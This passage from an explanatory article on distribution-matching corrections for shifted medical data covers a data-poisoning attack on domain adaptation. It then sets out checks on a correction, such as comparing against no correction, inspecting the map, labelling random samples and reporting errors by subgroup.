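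Matching has also removed real differences from biological data. In McCarter's bladder-cancer test, cancer and healthy tissue were slightly less distinct after marginal matching than with no correction, although the test did not measure effects on patients.

### Poisoned training data

Someone who can add examples to the training data can deliberately cause target classes to be matched with the wrong source classes. Mehra and colleagues added target images with false labels to the source data, equal in number to 10% of the target dataset. Training on source labels then moves these images towards the wrong class, and distribution matching moves the rest of the target images with them. In one digit task, a domain-adversarial network's accuracy fell from 92% to 1%. The MMD-based deep adaptation network's accuracy fell from 66% to 8% on one pair of office-object datasets. Adding the same number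 of mislabelled source images usually reduced accuracy much less.

The paper proposes no defence against poisoning, but the attack did less damage when the network started from features pretrained on a large image collection, and when the two domains were already similar. A method that also uses the model's predicted labels resisted small amounts of poison but failed with larger amounts.

False recordings can affect a map that the analyst fits without labels, although false labels can't. If 1% of target readings were 100 standard deviations too high, the target mean would rise by one standard deviation.

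### Checks on a correction

No single check covers all these failures. The table summarises six checks, most of which need few or no target labels.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| compare with no correction | a correction that adds nothing or does harm | errors that both versions make |
| apply the method where no shift exists | unstable fitting, too little data, harm from known differences in composition | problems specific to the new machine |
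| compare the populations | differences in recorded variables | differences in unrecorded variables |
| inspect the map | reversal, collapse, extreme scaling | a wrong map with plausible values |
| label a random target sample | large errors from any cause, including exchanged classes | small errors and errors in rare groups |
| report errors by subgroup | harm that an overall average hides | harm in small or unrecorded groups |

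A correction that helps on one dataset may not help on another, so it is worth comparing a corrected model with an uncorrected one. Ouyang and Key (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Generalization in the Presence of Distribution and Missingness*, tested the deep adaptation network on two real tabular datasets. It reduced the rMSE of bike-rental predictions from 116 to 106. On fraud detection, it scored 85.9% at ranking fraudulent transactions above honest ones, compared with 86.3% for ordinary training, a difference within the variation between runs.

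To compare the corrected and uncorrected models, the hospital needs diagnoses only for patients on whom the two disagree. In the two-group example, when 30% of target patients have seizures and the machine has not changed, Gaussian transport raises the error by 0.7 percentage points. The hospital needs about 3,700 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that increase, but it needs diagnoses only for the roughly 85 whose predictions the correction changes.

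The hospital can test the method where no shift exists by splitting its version 1 recordings at random and treating one half as the target. The correct map is then the identity, so any movement comes from sampling error or the optimiser. It can also resample the target half to match the ages and diagnoses of the version 2 patients. In the original two-group example, the hospital could then use the existing diagnoses to find that Gaussian transport raises the model's error to 59%, before it used the correction on any new patient.

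**Comparing the populations.** Age, sex and the reason for referral are usually on record, but estimating the share of patients with seizures requires some diagnoses. With 100 diagnosed patients, the standard error of that share is about 4 percentage points, which makes the offset in the two-group example uncertain by about 0.2. The old model's predictions can't replace the diagnoses, because it flags nearly everyone on uncorrected version 2 recordings. The populations can still differ in unrecorded variables. Tan and colleagues note that an analyst can't identify a change in the relation between the data's origin and the label if the origin is unrecorded and nothing else indicates it.

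To inspect the map for a single feature, the analyst can compare its slope with what engineers know about the two machines. For several features, the analyst should check the sign of the determinant and the largest and smallest factors by which the map stretches the data. A factor of 1,000, as in section three, would be an obvious warning, but a badly wrong map can also have a reasonable-looking slope, such as the 1.11 in the two-group example. The sign of the slope can't reveal opposite polarity under Gaussian transport, which always makes the slope positive.

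The hospital can check the corrected model by labelling a random sample of target cases. Twenty diagnoses are enough to distinguish an error rate of 6% from one of 59%. If the hospital rejects the correction after five or more mistakes, it has less than a 1% chance of making the wrong decision in either case. With the exchanged classes, all twenty predictions would be wrong. The sample must be random to estimate the overall error rate. Rabanser's team instead labelled the examples that a classifier most confidently identified as coming from the target. In their tests, this needed few labels and distinguished harmful from harmless shifts, but it measures accuracy only on the most unusual cases.

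**Reporting errors by subgroup.** Suppose the hospital keeps the Gaussian map from the two-group example and later uses it on a general population in which 5% of patients have seizures. The machine has still not changed. The model's overall error is 4.1% with or without the correction, but the correction raises the share of seizures missed from 7% to 78% and lowers the false alarm rate among healthy patients from 4% to 0.2%. This harm is visible only when error rates are reported separately for the two groups. At this prevalence, a random sample needs about 200 diagnoses to include ten patients with seizures.
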